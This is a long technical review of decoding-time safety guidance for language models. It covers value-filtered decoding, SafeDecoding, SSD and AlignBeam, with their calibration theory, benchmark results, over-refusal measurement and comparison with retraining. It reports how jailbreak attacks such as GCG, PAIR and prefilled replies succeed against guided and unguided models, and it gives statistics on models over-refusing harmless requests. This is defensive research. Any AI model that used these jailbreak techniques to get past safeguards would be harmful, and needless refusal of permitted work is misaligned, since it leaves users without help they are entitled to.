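On the arithmetic prompt, a wrong digit is as safe as the right one. An exact V would multiply every token's probability by the same factor, which rescaling would cancel, so even a large λ would leave the probabilities unchanged. An estimated V is rarely this uniform. If the classifier scores the wrong digit 0.99 and every other token 0.95, a λ of 10 raises the wrong digit's probability from 20% to 27%.

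### Three earlier uses of a score

Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al.) trains a scorer to predict the final reward from a partial response. In one version, the base model writes complete responses, a reward model rates them, and the scorer learns to predict each response's rating from each partial version of it. During generation, the program can either apply the Gibbs rule at each token or draw several blocks of tokens and keep the highest-scoring one.

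Token-by-token control barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness, while choosing between blocks improved them substantially. One reason may be that the scorers were inaccurate. Given two finished responses, they picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses a reward model directly. It adds a weighted reward to the base model's score for each of the most probable tokens and, under greedy selection, picks the token with the highest total. This raised the average reward by about 20% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, although the same reward model both guided the generation and measured the result. When the weight was too large, the text became less coherent, and beyond a certain point the reward also fell.

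A reward model trained on finished responses may be unreliable on unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that such training places no constraint on the scores of partial responses. In an extreme case, the reward could be zero until the last token, so the program would generate all earlier tokens without guidance. They address this by training the reward model on partial responses as well.

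*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CARDS, a method that scores text only at natural breaks, which it detects by a rise in the base model's uncertainty about the next token. CARDS accepts a segment if its reward reaches a threshold that rises during the response. Otherwise, it usually rejects the segment and draws another.

On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, CARDS took 76 minutes to write 100 responses, while writing 20 complete candidates per prompt and keeping the best took 235 minutes. CARDS reduced attack success on AdvBench only slightly, from 100% to 93%. Li and colleagues found that rewards at natural breaks predicted the final reward well, but *TreeBoN* (2024) reports little correlation between partial and final rewards a third of the way through responses longer than 128 tokens.

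None of these methods limits how many safe responses it changes. With a fixed λ, the Gibbs rule adjusts probabilities whenever the scores differ, even if every available token is safe enough.

### Filtering instead of reweighting

Value-filtered decoding, introduced by Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replaces the exponential with a cutoff, c. The program keeps tokens with a V of at least c, removes the others and renormalises:

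p(t) = p_base(t) / Z_c if V(t) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z_c is the total probability of the tokens that remain. Of all the distributions that give no probability to tokens below the cutoff, the renormalized distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If every token passes, it is the same as the base model's distribution.

The program samples tokens, so it doesn't need to score the whole vocabulary. It draws one token from the base model and keeps it if the estimated V is at least c. If not, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest estimate.

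Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with an exact V, filtering can't lower the expected safety of the response to any prompt. After the first accepted token, V is always at least c, and V is an average over the possible next tokens. Removing tokens whose V is below c from an average of at least c can only raise it. Repeating this argument from the last token back to the first gives the result for the whole response. The argument also shows that, from any point the filter reaches, the response ends safely with probability at least c.

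The floor is higher than that, because with an exact V every response would be safe at any cutoff c above zero, as long as some first token passes. Once a response is complete, V is either 1 or 0, so the cutoff rules out any last token that makes the response unsafe. An alternative always exists, because if the average V over the possible next tokens is at least c, at least one of them has a V of at least c. A real system has to trade safety against unnecessary interventions only because its estimate of V is imperfect and it draws a limited number of candidates.

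### Why the filter changes few safe responses

Einbinder and colleagues count an intervention as unnecessary if the base model's response would have been safe but V drops below c at some point while the model is writing it. Let p be the probability that the base model responds safely to a given prompt. The share of safe responses that the filter changes is then at most

c / (1 − c) × E[(1 − p) / p]

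where E is the average over safe responses. If p is the same for every prompt, the limits are as follows:

| Cutoff c | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 2.8% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 11.1% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 4.0% | 44.4% | No limit |

These numbers can be derived by counting. Suppose the base model writes 1,000 responses with a p of 0.9, so about 100 are unsafe, and we mark each response the first time V drops below 0.2. By the definition of V, at least 80% of the marked responses will be unsafe. Since only 100 responses are unsafe, at most 125 can be marked, and at most 25 of those are safe, or 2.8% of the 900 safe responses. With a cutoff of 0.5, at most 200 responses can be marked, and at most 100 of those are safe, or 11.1% of the safe responses.

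The formal proof uses a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. It tracks the quantity

S = (1 − V) / V × p / (1 − p)

S compares how probable the text so far is among unsafe responses with how probable it is among safe ones. V starts at p, so S starts at 1. A token twice as common in unsafe responses as in safe ones doubles S, but safe responses contain it half as often as unsafe ones do. These effects balance among safe responses, so the expected next value of S is its current value.

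Under Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, a fair game that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. When p is 0.9, V falls below 0.2 only if S exceeds 4 × 9, or 36, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/36, or about 2.8%. This limit holds however many tokens the response contains, because the theorem applies no matter how long the game lasts.

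Because prompts with a high p contribute more of the safe responses, the average simplifies to (1 − s)/s, where s is the overall share of safe responses. A developer therefore doesn't need to know p for each prompt. But since the limit is an average, the filter may change many more of the safe responses to some kinds of request if the base model answers those requests safely only half the time.

### Restoring control by calibration

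The proof holds only if V is exactly right on average at every step, and a learned estimate of V isn't. The estimate can dip by chance during a safe response, and a long response has hundreds of steps where this can happen.

Einbinder and colleagues trained a small neural network on the base model's internal activations, using 5,000 prompts per dataset and 16 or 24 responses per prompt. It separated safe from unsafe responses well, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, but its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 13 to 20 percentage points. Putting such an estimate into the formula would give an unreliable limit.

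They therefore set the cutoff from data:

1. The base model responds to a set of held-out prompts, and a judge model identifies the safe responses.
2. For each safe response, the program records the lowest estimate of V at any token.
3. The program chooses the highest cutoff that leaves no more than a permitted number of these lowest values below it.

With 860 safe responses and a target of 5%, 42 of them may fall below the cutoff, so the cutoff is the 43rd lowest value. A new safe response is equally likely to take any of the 861 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of falling below the cutoff is therefore at most 43/861, or just under 5%.

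This applies a general method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The limit holds even if the estimate of V is poor, but a poor estimate forces a lower cutoff, which gives less protection. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 860 independent responses, the true rate for a particular cutoff would usually lie between about 3.5% and 6.5%.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new response could have been any member of the calibration set. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that this may not hold in practice. For example, a cutoff calibrated on a dataset full of harmful requests is based partly on safe refusals, so it may give a different error rate in a service where most users want help with code.

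A developer might prefer to limit harmful responses directly. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate mobile phones, by calibrating how risky an action can be before the system blocks it. Stricter settings can only reduce harm there, because a blocked action does nothing. In text generation, rejecting a token leads to a different response, which may be worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the error can both rise and fall as the cutoff increases, it can exceed the calibrated limit by almost any amount. Harm after filtering may behave this way, but the number of unnecessary interventions doesn't, because raising the cutoff never removes one.

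### How errors in the score affect each rule

The third theoretical result concerns robustness. If each estimate of V is off by at most η, the filter can misclassify only tokens whose true V is within η of the cutoff. In the harmful example, the nearest token is 0.3 from the cutoff, so errors smaller than that don't affect the filter.

Under the Gibbs rule, any error in the estimates changes the probabilities, unless all the errors are equal. If estimates are off by at most η, the probabilities can shift by up to tanh(λη/2) in total variation distance. With η = 0.1, up to 10% of the probability can move at λ = 2, and up to 46% at λ = 10.

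The comparison reverses when many tokens have values close to the cutoff, because a small error can then remove most of the acceptable tokens or admit most of the unacceptable ones.

Einbinder and colleagues also derive a condition under which the filter chooses safer tokens than the Gibbs rule when both use wrong estimates. The derivation assumes a specific error that pushes every estimate towards the cutoff, and past it if the true value is close enough. The condition holds if the filter's probability of choosing a token truly below the cutoff, plus the Gibbs rule's probability of choosing one truly above it, is less than 1. In simulations with an artificial vocabulary of 50 tokens, the filter did better in all 20 cases, including one in which the condition failed. This supports the algebra but doesn't show how often real estimates have errors of this kind.

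### What the guarantee leaves open

The calibrated limit applies to how many safe responses the filter changes but not to how much it changes each one, so replacing a single comma counts the same as turning an answer into a refusal. It also doesn't guarantee that a changed response will be as helpful as the original.

A low rate of unnecessary interventions can also come with little protection. *CURA* (2026) studies alarms for agents that operate computers. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% on unseen successful runs, but the alarm caught only 41% of failures.

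The proof that filtering can't reduce expected safety no longer applies once V is an estimate. Einbinder and colleagues published six pairs of responses. In three, the filter turned an unsafe response into a safe one, and in the other three it did the opposite. In one of the failures, the original response discouraged making an incendiary weapon, while the filtered one went on to describe it.

The safety floor also fails when every sampled candidate is below the cutoff, because the program then has to accept one of them as a fallback. At a target of 45%, the fallback rate was about 5% on each dataset, but at a target of 85% it reached 68% on one of them. Drawing 80 candidates instead of 40 didn't help, though it should have reduced the rate if the program had only been missing rare acceptable tokens. More likely, the estimate of V sometimes put nearly every continuation below the cutoff,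 which can't happen with an exact V after the first accepted token.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) pursues the complementary guarantee that the response is safe with probability one. Limiting the rate of unnecessary interventions doesn't guarantee this, whatever limit a developer chooses.

### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues list three base models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, but every result attributed to a specific model comes from Mistral. The prompts came from the datasets HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and each point on the trade-off curves is an average over 500 prompts. They drew the curves by varying the target for value-filtered decoding and the main strength setting of Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS.

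Value-filtered decoding stayed much closer to the base model's responses than the other methods did at similar levels of safety. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as they did, and sometimes better, though it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the target on all three datasets, as the calibration theorem predicts.

All four methods used the same estimate of V, so this is a fair comparison of rules for using a score but a weaker test of the original methods. Controlled Decoding had worked best on blocks of tokens, and CARDS was designed for whole segments, but here both chose individual tokens. The other methods also applied their scores throughout every response. A Gibbs rule that set λ to zero whenever the base model's expected V was already high enough would have been a closer comparison.

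These are the results on HH-RLHF with up to 40 candidates per token. The unguided base model was harmless in 84% of cases.

| Target for unnecessary interventions | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57.4 |
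| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 44.7 |

At a target of 5%, the only one most people would call strict, the filter brought no measurable gain in safety on HH-RLHF or BeaverTails. On BeaverTails, 86.5% of responses were harmless at that target, compared with 86% without guidance. The clear gains came at targets of 25% or more on HH-RLHF and 45% or more on BeaverTails. On HH-RLHF, those gains meant changing roughly four safe responses for each unsafe one prevented.

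At the 5% target, the filter seems to detect most unsafe responses but often fail to make them safe. It changed about 17 responses in every 100, and no more than about four of those changes can have been unnecessary if the limit held. It must therefore have changed most of the 16 or so unsafe responses, yet about as many unsafe responses remained. The base model probably generated other harmful text using tokens that passed the low cutoff. A system could use the same cutoff as an alarm and then use a safety expert to select the next words, which might prevent more harm without changing more safe responses. The experiments didn't test this combination.

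The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret. The judge was instructed to rate compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so some of the decline is what a safety method should produce. The differences between neighbouring rows are also smaller than the statistical error of about 3.5 points. The experiments did not test reasoning or include a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

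To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates of V and compared the filter with Controlled Decoding at five noise levels on each of three datasets. The filter produced a higher share of harmless responses in 14 of the 15 settings. The exception was BeaverTails at the second-highest noise level, where 89.0% of the filter's responses were harmless, compared with 90.0% for Controlled Decoding. That gap and several of the others were within the margin of error.

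That count says less about robustness than it seems to, because one of the five levels was no noise at all, and the filter was already ahead there on every dataset. The change from no noise to the most noise is more informative:

| Dataset | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
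| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

On two of the three datasets, noise reduced the filter's safety more than it reduced Controlled Decoding's. The settings may explain this. The filter ran at targets of 45% to 85%, while Controlled Decoding ran at a λ of 0.2, the weakest value in the experiments. At that setting, even the largest possible difference in V changes the relative probability of two tokens by only 22%, so noise in V has little effect. The test shows that a filter at a strong setting remains useful with noisy estimates, but a comparison at higher values of λ would test the theory better.

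The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, supplied the safety labels for training the estimate of V, selected the safe responses for calibration and judged the final results. If it consistently mistakes some harmful responses for safe ones, the filter learns to let them through and the evaluation counts them as successes. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of its labels by hand and, after revising its instructions to improve agreement, agreed with 91.4%. The remaining disagreement, about 9%, is nearly as large as the gain in harmlessness at the 45% target on HH-RLHF.

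## How are the settings tuned, and how far can the reported results be trusted?

Value-filtered decoding sets its cutoff from a stated error rate. Most guidance weights are less well justified, because developers tried a few values on a few attacks and kept one that worked.

### How researchers chose the settings

Xu and colleagues swept SafeDecoding's settings only on Vicuna, then used the same weight for every base model. They measured attack success and harmfulness but not helpfulness, so the sweep can show where extra guidance stops adding protection, but not how much that protection reduces helpfulness.

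Wang and colleagues set the weights separately for Vicuna and Llama 2. Their sweep, on Llama 2 7B, also measured only safety, and it used three attacks that appear in their main results. The best value depended on the attack. Raising the intersection weight from 0.4 to 0.6 made prefilling attacks more successful but lowered the success rates of GCG and PAIR from 4% to 2%, a change of one request out of 50 for each.

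Shen and colleagues also measured utility before choosing their two extreme weights, but on GSM8K and FalseReject, which they used again in their final comparison. The risk score of 5 that separates the two weights is simply the midpoint of the scale.

Chawla and colleagues tried a range of weights and numbers of guided steps for AlignBeam on AdvBench, *XSTest* and other sets, and they took their headline figures from the same sets. They sensibly used 20 guided steps for the model that had refused and then complied, but that model's score is partly a result of fitting the settings to the test data.

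Choosing a setting by its results on the test prompts makes the setting look better than it is. Suppose four settings all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and a researcher tests each on a fresh sample of 50 requests and reports the lowest rate. The reported rate would average about 6%. The bias is smaller if all four settings are tested on the same 50 requests, because their results then tend to rise and fall together.

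### A sounder procedure

A developer could avoid most of these problems as follows:

1. Divide the harmful and harmless prompts into a tuning set and a test set, and keep some kinds of attack out of the tuning set altogether.
2. Decide on the highest tolerable over-refusal rate and the largest tolerable loss of task accuracy before looking at any safety results.
3. Sweep the settings of every method on the tuning set, with as much effort for rival methods as for one's own.
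4. Among the settings that stay within the limits, choose the one with the lowest attack success rate.
5. Run that setting once on the test set and report the margin of error.
6. Plot the whole trade-off curve for each method, so that readers with other priorities can compare them.

In AlignBeam's sweep, a developer who allowed refusals of at most 20% on OR-Bench-Hard would choose a weight of 0.75, at which the system refused 19.2% of those harmless prompts and 93.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. A weight of 0.50 would just miss the limit, with refusal rates of 20.2% on OR-Bench-Hard and 94.4% on AdvBench. But the experiment used 855 OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so each over-refusal rate has a margin of error of almost three percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the two settings.

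Whole curves matter because a comparison at one setting can make a trade-off look like a real improvement. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*. While training a 7-billion-parameter model for safety, they removed 577 of 26,872 training examples, in which the preferred response looked clearly less safe than the rejected one. With the same training settings, the cleaned data produced a much safer model. But when they trained models at many strengths, those with and without the cleaned data mostly fell on the same curve, so the extra safety came with the usual loss of helpfulness.

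Few of the guidance experiments follow the whole procedure. Shen et al. and Chawla et al. plotted curves for their own methods but compared them with other methods only at single settings. The experiments on value-filtered decoding come closest. They have held-out calibration prompts, a limit set in advance and curves for four methods, but the limit covers changes to safe responses, not over-refusal itself.

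Papers in this field also report little about the uncertainty in their results. Chawla and colleagues tried three random seeds. The combined refusal rate on two large sets of harmful prompts stayed between 90.1% and 90.8%, but the rate on a set of 62 prompts ranged from 64.5% to 79.0%. Many attack tests in this field use only 50 prompts, so even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

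Results also differ between laboratories before anyone applies a defence. These are the attack success rates against undefended models in three papers:

| Base model and attack | SafeDecoding paper | SSD paper | NGSD paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, GCG | 100% | 86% | 96% |
| Vicuna 7B, PAIR | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 32% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B, PAIR | 18% | 4% | 26% |

The SafeDecoding paper scored replies with keywords and the other two papers used a judge model, but the last two columns also differ greatly from each other. Both attacks search for prompts automatically, and a different search can find stronger or weaker prompts, so a rate from one paper is a poor baseline for a defence in another.

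### What the over-refusal tests contain

*XSTest* uses handwritten prompts. The safe ones are grouped into ten types, including words with two meanings, figurative language and questions about historical events, so errors are easy to interpret. But the prompts are short, and many look unsafe because of one alarming word, so a system can do well on *XSTest* and still refuse a long request whose purpose only becomes clear from its context.

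*OR-Bench* is much larger because language models wrote it. One model produced harmful prompts and rewrote them as requests that only sound harmful, and other models filtered out those that still seemed dangerous, leaving about 80,000. OR-Bench-Hard is a subset of about 1,000 that several leading models refused. The filter makes mistakes, so a careful person might refuse some of the "harmless" requests too. Because the hard subset was selected using those particular models' refusals, it may also miss the kinds of harmless requests that a newly trained safety expert would refuse.

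FalseReject also uses language models to write harmless requests on sensitive subjects, with human checks on the test set. Its prompts give more context than those in *XSTest*. Since every request is harmless, a system that answers everything gets a perfect score, so researchers also need to test it on a set of harmful requests. Shen and colleagues used scoring in which a response that withholds part of the answer counts as much as a full one. Guidance could therefore make answers considerably vaguer without lowering the score.

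None of the three is a sample of ordinary requests. If one request in 200 to a general service resembles these prompts, a rise of 20 percentage points in over-refusal on the test would affect about one request in 1,000. If one request in five resembles them, as might happen at a service for hospital pharmacists, the same rise would affect one in 25.

Researchers also report *XSTest* results in ways that readers can't compare directly. Wang and colleagues give the share of the 250 safe prompts that a system refuses, and Chawla and colleagues give the share of all 450 prompts. Shen and colleagues combine both kinds of error:

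wrong rate = (250/450) × share of safe prompts fully or partly refused + (200/450) × share of unsafe prompts fully answered

If guidance prevented 20 harmful answers and caused 20 needless refusals, this rate would not change at all.

### How scoring changes the verdict

Researchers count refusals either by searching for stock phrases (string matching) or by asking a judge model to classify each reply. Wang and colleagues did both for the safe *XSTest* prompts, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The last row is a version of Llama 2 that they retrained to recover from harmful openings:

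| System | Refused, by model judge | Refused, by string matching |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| Retrained Llama 2 | 29.6% | 49.2% |

The judge counted 71 refusals from SafeDecoding and 74 from the retrained model, a negligible difference. String matching counted 164 and 123, which makes SafeDecoding look much worse. At least 93 of SafeDecoding's replies must have contained a refusal phrase even though the judge didn't count them as refusals. In many of these, the guidance probably produced an opening apology and the base model then answered the question. The judge's count is probably closer to what a user would experience, though an unnecessary apology is still a flaw.

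Phrase lists can be crude. The one Chawla and colleagues used includes "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", so a good answer to the shop owner would count as a refusal if it mentioned that shoplifting is illegal.

A list of refusal phrases can also miss real refusals. When Chawla and colleagues replaced their usual expert with the Llama 3.1 8B chat model, a judge rated 99.6% of the guided replies on AdvBench as safe, but string matching found refusals in only 7.1%. They attribute the gap to polite refusals worded in ways the list didn't cover. They call string matching conservative because it understates how much safer their method makes a model. On harmless prompts, though, missed refusals understate over-refusal, which makes the method look better. With the Llama expert, string matching found refusals on 14.0% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 22.3% with the usual expert. The Llama expert may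 be better calibrated, or it may just phrase its refusals differently.

A model judge is useful only if it measures the property being reported. For harmless prompts, Chawla and colleagues used Llama Guard, which labels a response safe or unsafe and doesn't detect refusals. By this measure, the Llama 3.1 chat model without guidance had an "accuracy" of 44.4% on *XSTest*, which is exactly 200 out of 450. A system would get that score if all its responses to unsafe prompts counted as right and all its responses to harmless prompts counted as wrong. The scoring program apparently counted a response to a harmless prompt as right only if Llama Guard labelled it unsafe. If so, the paper's judge-based figures for harmless prompts don't measure over-refusal, and only the string-matching figures are usable.

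A second apparent error makes AlignBeam look worse than it is. Chawla and colleagues describe OR-Bench-Toxic as a set of harmless prompts, but it is the part of *OR-Bench* that contains harmful ones. They therefore report the rise in refusals on these prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, from 12.3% to 56.8%, as over-refusal, when it is mostly an improvement.

A reply can also avoid every refusal phrase and still be unhelpful. Tran and colleagues found that safety training made words such as "Unfortunately" more likely even after prompts made of random tokens. Their method, Token-level Safety-Debiased Inference (TSDI), estimates this bias from 500 random prompts and subtracts it from the logits of the first 20 tokens. The share of harmless prompts answered without a refusal phrase rose clearly at every training strength. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings improved less, especially for the least helpful models,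 because some replies no longer opened with a refusal but remained unhelpful.

### Why chat ratings can hide damage

Just-Eval, which several of these papers use, asks a judge model to rate ordinary answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth. Shen and colleagues report the average rating alongside GSM8K accuracy:

| Base model | Rating, no defence | Rating, SafeDecoding | GSM8K, no defence | GSM8K, SafeDecoding |
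|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4.29 | 4.01 | 21.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.75 | 4.45 | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.83 | 4.31 | 93.2% | 82.3% |

On Vicuna, the rating fell by less than 7% while the number of correct solutions halved. Many everyday requests have lots of acceptable answers, so changing a word in one usually does less harm than changing a word in a calculation. A judge may also rate a clear, fluent explanation highly even if it contains a mistake.

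A model's style can raise its ratings while its ability declines. When Wang and colleagues retrained Vicuna to recover from harmful openings, its score for being engaging rose from 3.93 to 4.36, while its GSM8K score fell from 24.6 to 11.0. They attributed the higher rating mainly to friendly openings such as "Of course! I'm happy to help", learned from the ordinary examples in the training data. Limiting replies to about their original length made little difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of retraining cut the GSM8K score from 81.8 to 10.3, but the clarity rating fell only from 4.89 to 4.50.

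Mathematics tests have the opposite weakness, so a developer needs both kinds of test. School arithmetic rarely leads even a cautious expert model to refuse, so these tests can miss over-refusal. For example, SecDecoding's severe over-refusal on Qwen3 32B barely affected its GSM8K accuracy.

### Retests of SafeDecoding

Shen and colleagues wanted to know whether NGSD beat SafeDecoding because of its algorithm or because of its expert's training data. They ran SafeDecoding with two other experts. One was NGSD's own small expert. The other was a new one that they fine-tuned with LoRA on the same kind of recovery examples. These are some of the attack success rates:

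| Base model and attack | Original expert | NGSD's small expert | New LoRA expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, GCG | 0% | 92% | 46% |
| Vicuna 7B, PAIR | 4% | 16% | 62% |
| Vicuna 7B, 20 prefilled tokens | 67.3% | 58.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, 20 prefilled tokens | 27.9% | 24.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 20 prefilled tokens | 46.1% | 7.3% | 44.5% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that SafeDecoding becomes unstable and that NGSD's gains come from its algorithm. The Vicuna results support the first conclusion, but they are a harsh test of the original design because neither replacement expert learned from the base model's own refusals. SafeDecoding relies on that training to keep the two models' top tokens similar. When few of these tokens overlap, the intersection set may leave out the best refusal words, and a weight of 3 then amplifies differences in style. Shen and colleagues don't mention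 retuning the weight, the candidate set or the number of guided tokens. The experiment shows that developers can't put an arbitrary expert into SafeDecoding and keep the default settings, but not how well a retuned version would work.

The lower rows weaken the second point. On Llama 3.1, SafeDecoding with the small expert let through 7.3% of the prefilling attacks, while SSD with the same expert let through 4.9% and NGSD 3.6%. Most of the protection on Llama 3.1 therefore seems to come from the expert's training. The algorithm matters more on Vicuna, where SafeDecoding with the same expert let through 58.5% of the attacks and NGSD only 3.9%.

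Chawla and colleagues also compared SafeDecoding with AlignBeam on an untuned Qwen2.5 7B model. With the 7-billion-parameter chat model as expert, SafeDecoding raised the share of safe responses on a standard set of harmful prompts from 47.3% to 87.4%, and AlignBeam to 98.2%. With a half-billion-parameter expert, SafeDecoding reached 59.3% and AlignBeam 80.2%. The paper lists only one set of settings for the comparison, a weight of 0.5 over six steps. If SafeDecoding ran with these settings, it had a sixth of its usual weight, and the comparison is weak evidence of how the method performs as Xu and colleagues designed it.

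Tran and colleagues kept SafeDecoding's original settings. Their base model was a version of Alpaca 7B that they had trained to be helpful, and the experts were versions of that model with further safety training. They tested safety on adult content, where earlier safety-trained models had done worst. SafeDecoding preserved helpfulness but made the responses only slightly safer, and TSDI achieved a better trade-off.

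This retest is fairer in one respect, because the experts came from the base model itself. But the experts were trained on pairs of better and worse responses, not on the base model's refusals, and Tran and colleagues didn't tune SafeDecoding's weight for them. The base model may also have had too little safety training to continue a refusal after the second token, as may have happened with Dolphin. Even so, Tran and colleagues showed that models with good overall safety scores could be weak in one category. Most of the guidance papers give a single figure for each attack, which could hide such a weakness.

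### Larger models, longer tasks and determined attackers

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A few tests use models with 32 and 70 billion, but SecDecoding failed in opposite ways on two of these larger models, which suggests that results don't carry over reliably.

The prompts are mostly single questions. Chawla and colleagues used prompts of at most 200 tokens and stopped replies after 150 tokens in the safety tests. Cutting off a reply can make a system look less safe if it removes a refusal, or safer if it removes harmful content.

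The attacks are usually fixed in advance as well. Wang and colleagues, for example, generated the GCG and PAIR prompts for each base model. An attacker who could test prompts against the guided system would probably achieve a higher success rate than those published. Chawla and colleagues explicitly excluded such attacks and multi-turn conversations. Xu and colleagues expected new attacks on SafeDecoding and proposed choosing the weight and the number of guided tokens at random to make the defense less predictable, but left this for later work.

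Agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, add difficulties that single-question tests can't show. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks in a simulated environment with 53 tools. Their results indicate what a test of guidance by a safety expert would have to measure, though they didn't test such guidance themselves.

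When the agents had to choose their own tools, Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 27.2% of the harmful tasks. When the program supplied the right tool at each step, it refused 70.1%. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 77.9% to 91.5%. The models identified potential harm in more than 99% of the harmful tasks when asked beforehand, so failure to notice harm doesn't fully explain why they didn't refuse more often. They also refused less often when a task's harmful purpose was better hidden.

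Guiding the first two tokens of an agent's first message would have little effect on a harmful tool call ten steps later. A system could repeat the guidance at every step, but a small expert would then have many more chances to disrupt harmless work.

Refusal rates can also mislead. Some agents in the study seemed safer on longer tasks, but Ma and colleagues attribute this to agents failing at the task in ways that looked like refusal. A weak expert that made an agent less competent could produce the same false improvement. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured the share of harmful steps an agent carried out. A test of guidance would need both that figure and the share of harmless tasks the agent finished.

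## When is guidance during generation better than retraining or filtering?

A developer who wants a safer model can also retrain it, or add a filter that blocks harmful requests and replies. Guidance has preserved models' abilities better than quick fine-tuning, but newer training methods narrow that advantage. A good filter also blocks more harmful output than guidance does.

### Retraining the same model

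Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna and two Llama models on the kind of recovery examples they had used to train SSD's small expert. This allows a direct comparison between teaching a large model to recover from a harmful opening and borrowing that skill from a small one. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates:

| Base model | Version | 20 prefilled tokens | PAIR | GSM8K score |
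|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Original | 68.8% | 80% | 24.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | Guided by SSD | 10.3% | 18% | 22.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | Retrained | 26.7% | 2% | 11.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 34.2% | 4% | 15.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Guided by SSD | 5.8% | 4% | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Retrained | 4.5% | 4% | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 49.8% | Not tested | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Guided by SSD | 5.9% | Not tested | 75.2 |
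| Llama 3.1 8B | Retrained | 1.5% | Not tested | 10.3 |

Neither SSD nor retraining is safer overall. On Vicuna, SSD did much better against prefilled replies, but retraining did much better against attacks in the prompt. Retraining also cut the success rates of GCG and DeepInception to zero, compared with 10% and 8% for SSD. On Llama 2, the two differ by only four prefilled replies out of 330.

SSD kept more mathematical ability than retraining did on all three models, but the training data may explain part of this advantage. Qi and colleagues designed the retraining recipe for Llama 2 and included ordinary instructions with Llama 2's own answers to protect the model's usefulness. Wang and colleagues used the same data for Vicuna, so Vicuna was probably learning to imitate another model. Retraining lowered the GSM8K score by 27% on Llama 2, 55% on Vicuna and 87% on Llama 3.1. The losses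 on Vicuna and Llama 3.1 might have been smaller if the training data had included each model's own answers.

### How large is the safety tax?

Research on reasoning models supports this suspicion. *Safety Tax* measured what 1,000 safety examples did to s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. One set of examples, SafeChain, contains long reasoning about each request. The other, DirectRefusal, contains a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. Reasoning accuracy is the average over three tests:

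| Safety training data | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training can also make a model less capable without making it safer. After SafeChain training, another reasoning model, LIMO, lost eight percentage points on graduate-level science questions, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one point. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, so training may do less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing.

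Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, rephrase safety examples in its own words and then trained it on the results. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples reduced its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rephrased ones reduced it only to 48.7%. Average safety on three tests rose from 38.3% to 99.5% with the original examples and to 96.3% with the rephrased ones. Rephrasing therefore prevented about three quarters of the accuracy loss, with a slightly smaller gain in safety.

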